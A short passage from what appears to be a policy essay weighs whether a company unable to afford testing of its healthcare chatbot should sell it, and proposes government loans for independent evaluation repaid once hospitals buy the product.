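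A company that can't afford to test its chatbot is a harder case. It may be reasonable to say the company should not sell the chatbot until it can, but keeping it off the market also does harm if it would help people who have no other support. A government could lend the company the money for an independent evaluation and require repayment once hospitals started buying the chatbot. The public would bear the loss if the chatbot failed its tests or nobody wanted it, but would not be making a gift to the owners of a successful company.
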